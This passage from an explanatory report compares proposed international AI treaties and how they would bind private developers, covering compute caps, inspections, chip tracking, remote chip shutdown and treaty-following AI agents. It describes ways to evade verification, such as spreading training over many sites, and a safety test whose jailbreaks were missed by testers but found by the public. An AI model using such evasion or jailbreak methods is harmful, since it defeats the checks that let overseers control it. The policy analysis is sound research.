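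Beijing has followed through on such threats before. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The next month China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that makers of chips, cars and weapons need. The rules copied the American method by requiring licences for some goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Both governments suspended their measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

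Retaliation could also make an AI treaty harder to negotiate. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, though she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. An analyst quoted in the same article thinks Beijing would prefer to wait for Washington's next move.

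Partner countries may object too. According to VOA, the State Department announced on 15 November that Singapore and eight other countries had joined the United States in a declaration promising to work together against the smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day, the United States added Singapore to its list of countries where buyers of advanced chips need a licence.

Port inspections and the Montreal Protocol gave outsiders a way to comply. A shipowner could repair the ship, and a government could meet the limits on chemicals without joining. The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a Chinese developer cannot change by behaving well, although BIS may still grant a licence. If the members of an AI treaty held all companies, including their own, to the same standard, other governments would have weaker grounds for retaliation. Washington might still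 object. On the day the chip rule took effect, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

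## How do the proposed AI treaties deal with private developers?

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the treaty texts that would limit frontier training. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has 15 articles and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar agreement led by the United States and China.

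*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a less drastic Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules. All three proposals put obligations on states but differ in how far inspectors and penalties would reach into a company.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
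|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States, for themselves and for everyone under their jurisdiction | States, for private and public models, ideally including military ones | States that export advanced chips |
| Who reports | States, to a new agency | Cloud companies, to a national authority | Chip makers, sellers and large buyers, to a registry |
| Whom inspectors may check | Data centres, AI organisations and researchers | Models, developers and data centres | Chip suppliers and the largest data centres |
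| Whom it penalises | Researchers and organisations under national law, states through the agency, and anyone by force as a last resort | Developers, whose work governments must pause | Countries without certified rules |

### How low the MIRI limits are

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each state party must ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry one out. The state must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an International Superintelligence Agency before they start. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

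The table compares the ban with some well-known models. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from Belfield, those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B from Scher and colleagues, and the estimate for Grok 4 from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
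| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | About 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Leading developers seldom disclose how much compute they use to train their newest models, but a ban at this limit would stop all frontier training. California's law on frontier developers applies only from 10^26 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international rules ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

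Under the draft, companies could keep running their existing models but could hardly improve them, because further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. For GPT-4, that is half a per cent of the original training compute.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and nearly five years to reach the level at which training is banned. A cluster small enough to go undeclared would therefore be of little use for a banned run unless somebody linked it to many others. But the rule would apply to universities, hospitals and small cloud companies as well as to the few firms that train frontier models.

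### What governments would have to make companies do

Article I of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires each state party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. If a developer hides a forbidden run from a competent regulator, the government has prohibited the run but not prevented it. The draft doesn't settle whether the government has then broken the treaty. The Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted a similar duty, on states that sponsor mining companies, as a duty to make best efforts.

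A government that discovers a forbidden run must halt it and report it to the agency. However, the draft doesn't protect the government from sanctions over the run itself, even if it reports promptly, so officials might prefer to stop the run without reporting it.

The government files the reports on permitted runs, but the developer supplies the contents, including all the training code and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff must also get supervised access to the training data, and copies of the model during training if they ask. The agency has 30 days to object and can extend that period. Training code is a large part of the recipe for a model, and the Chemical Weapons Convention never requires a thiodiglycol producer to disclose its recipe. The agency must keep the information secret unless it finds a violation.

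States parties would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to find all the covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. National laws would have to be ready before then. Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, a third of its parties still lacked complete laws to implement it. None of the MIRI articles would compensate the chips' owners, most of which are private companies.

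Read literally, one sentence in Article I would bar companies from owning or operating chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It allows only "Parties to the Treaty" to do so, and only states can be parties. The drafters probably meant to exclude countries outside the treaty, since other articles assume that private entities will keep training small models. They say they are not well versed in international law. Adding "and persons under their jurisdiction" would fix the sentence.

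The whistleblower clause comes closest to a direct obligation on companies. It makes contract terms that stop employees, contractors or suppliers from reporting violations "void and unenforceable". In a monist state such as the Netherlands, a judge could probably apply this to a developer's non-disclosure agreement without a new national law.

### From inspectors to air strikes

The agency would monitor declared data centres continuously, using on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft also restricts research into more capable or efficient AI, because better algorithms would weaken a compute limit. The agency could place auditors inside organisations that used to do such research, and track where their former researchers live and work.

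Under the MIRI draft, eight of the 15 members of the agency's Executive Council would have to vote for a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A developer's home state could block an inspection more easily under the MIRI draft, because it would only have to keep eight members from voting in favor.

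Under the draft treaty, each state party must set penalties for people and organisations that do restricted research. The draft specifies no penalty for a company that exceeds the training limit, so national law would have to supply one. If a state breaks the treaty, the council can call for sanctions, demand more monitoring or require the state to give up AI hardware.

Article XII of the treaty allows force as a last resort. If there is credible evidence that a "State or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, a state party may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. A foreign air force could therefore bomb a company's data centre, although the company would owe no duties under the treaty. The strike would also hit the host country, even if it had no part in the project.

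A state that joins the treaty accepts the risk that others will use force to stop a private training run, but a country outside the treaty does not. To justify force against such a country, the drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a private training run is one. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

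### Safety institutes and chip controls

Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise a compute threshold. They would test any model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the work. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

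An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The Chinese government would have to trust an American institute's judgement of OpenAI's models, and the US government would have to trust a Chinese institute's judgement of DeepSeek's. The UK institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe. The recommendations also include no penalty for a government that ignores a bad result.

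Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would include a chain of custody, under which the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it.

Future chips could also be designed to slow down or stop unless their electronic certificates were regularly renewed. By withholding renewal, the issuer could shut down a developer's cluster abroad without involving a court or an inspector. After the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, many buyers would probably refuse chips that a foreign government could switch off.

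### Companies and the end of the treaty

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a cap like MIRI's might end, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed it. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

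Companies would have a financial interest in meeting the conditions for resuming training, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. Finke gives an example of a misleading safety test. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty relied on the first test, developers could resume training with a model that was still easy to misuse.

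If a treaty had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a much larger training run. If governments instead agreed to raise the cap on training runs after a period without AI incidents, an opponent of AI could cause an incident to keep the cap in place.

Finke encourages frontier developers to turn their release standards into conditions a treaty could use. These companies know the technology best, but they would be helping to write the test for lifting a limit on their own business. Independent scientists could draft the conditions and use the companies' proposals as evidence.

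A treaty's notice period for withdrawal also affects how companies would lobby. Finke suggests four months, the time the fastest builders took to complete a frontier data centre, because he assumes that a country outside the treaty might catch up. A developer that persuaded its government to withdraw could start training within four months. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and makes the departing state remove or disable its large chip clusters first, so a developer would have much less reason to ask its government to leave.

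### Cheating states and cheating companies

Research on verification mostly ignores the possibility that a developer and its government want different things. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments are heavily involved in AI development and that the cheaters are states with billions of dollars to spend. They ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement.

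Assuming that the cheater is a government is cautious, because a method that can catch a government should usually also catch a company. It also leads to very demanding standards. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so a 100-day run would take over 27 years. A company with impatient investors might give up if the run took only ten times as long. Scher and Thiergart recommend studying national regulation and weaker cheaters separately.

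The best way to catch a violation depends on who wants to commit it:

| Who wants to cheat | Who could expose it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The company, against its government's wishes | The government, using police, tax records and electricity bills | A capable regulator that must tell the treaty body |
| The government, using a reluctant company | Staff, managers, suppliers and foreign customers | Protection for whistleblowers, including asylum |
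| Both | Other governments, and some of the staff | Foreign inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence |

When a developer violates a treaty against its government's wishes, the government is the treaty body's ally and can handle much of the problem through ordinary law enforcement. The treaty body mainly has to check that the regulator is competent and honest. Violations ordered by the government are harder to deal with, because the people who could expose them live under that government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes options for protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. Private ownership helps here because a company has more outsiders than a military laboratory, such as investors, auditors and landlords, who may notice a large secret project.

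A company that obeys the treaty may still resist inspection to protect its trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart discuss a method that would reveal little, in which inspectors limit how fast data can move between a group of, say, 128 chips and the outside world. The chips could still exchange data quickly with one another and send text to customers, but the group could not join thousands of other chips in a training run, which requires much more traffic. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

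Most of the other methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away, while inspectors could start counting chips now. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Even centres with about 5,000 chips might then need monitoring, which would affect many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

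### Moving development into a public project

Governments could avoid the problem of private developers by doing frontier training themselves. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals of this kind. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose allowing training above 10^24 FLOP only in a Multinational AGI Consortium. A draft by Tolga Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and bans training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone.

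Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project and grow if that worked. It would then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and only after that seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that training will soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. If past trends continued, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents. The total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

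A government that owned the project could carry out a limit on training by giving orders to its own staff, much as it did with New START's limits on missiles. It would still need a national law to forbid private companies to train rival models. Existing developers would demand compensation or a share in the project.

The main objection to the project is that it would hold too much power. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful even compared with a single signatory state, and that governments may therefore never create one. He adds that if the treaty could not end until a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the treaty in force by staying out. Under an American-led version, China would face one state-backed rival instead of several companies. The project would also leave far fewer private witnesses who could expose cheating by a government.

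Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international research institute, so their rules would also apply to a joint laboratory. That would limit the danger of accidents there but would not settle who controls the results.

### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing AI agents to follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If an official told an agent to break into another country's power grid and the treaty banned such attacks, the agent would refuse.

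Other governments could check the agent's design instead of monitoring everything it did, so a state would have to reveal fewer secrets. The agent would need to interpret the treaty, using either the Vienna Convention's general rules or special rules backed by an arbitration body. The paper also proposes that the law treat the agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it.

This proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work. To reach companies, states parties would have to require treaty-following agents in licences or as a condition of selling in their markets. The paper briefly mentions such conditions for middle powers. The rule would also have to cover internal use, or it would miss cases like the Medicare portal.

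The main objection to relying on treaty-following AI is that nobody can reliably make the most capable systems obey. Scher and Thiergart think that treaty-following behaviour is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for future ones. The method would be least reliable when a treaty depended on it most. Users can also remove safety training from published weights, and a government would need proof that the agent it had tested was the one in use. Secure hardware could check this, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

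### What governments are discussing at the UN and in Shanghai

Governments have chosen much looser forms of cooperation than the proposed treaties. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and scheduled the first two dialogue meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can limit AI training or inspect companies, and both cover only non-military AI.

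Companies can take part in the dialogue, as can researchers and campaigners, but governments run it. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The United States had told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

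The UN talks closest to producing an AI treaty are about autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and an expert group was due to present elements of a possible agreement to a review conference in November 2026. Any agreement would bind armed forces and affect AI developers mainly as their suppliers.

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. China presented it as a body for governments that would promote joint research, help poorer countries get access to AI and coordinate rules and standards. An action plan that China published the same day encouraged AI companies from different countries to hold talks with one another, but it did not give them a vote in the organisation or require them to report to it.
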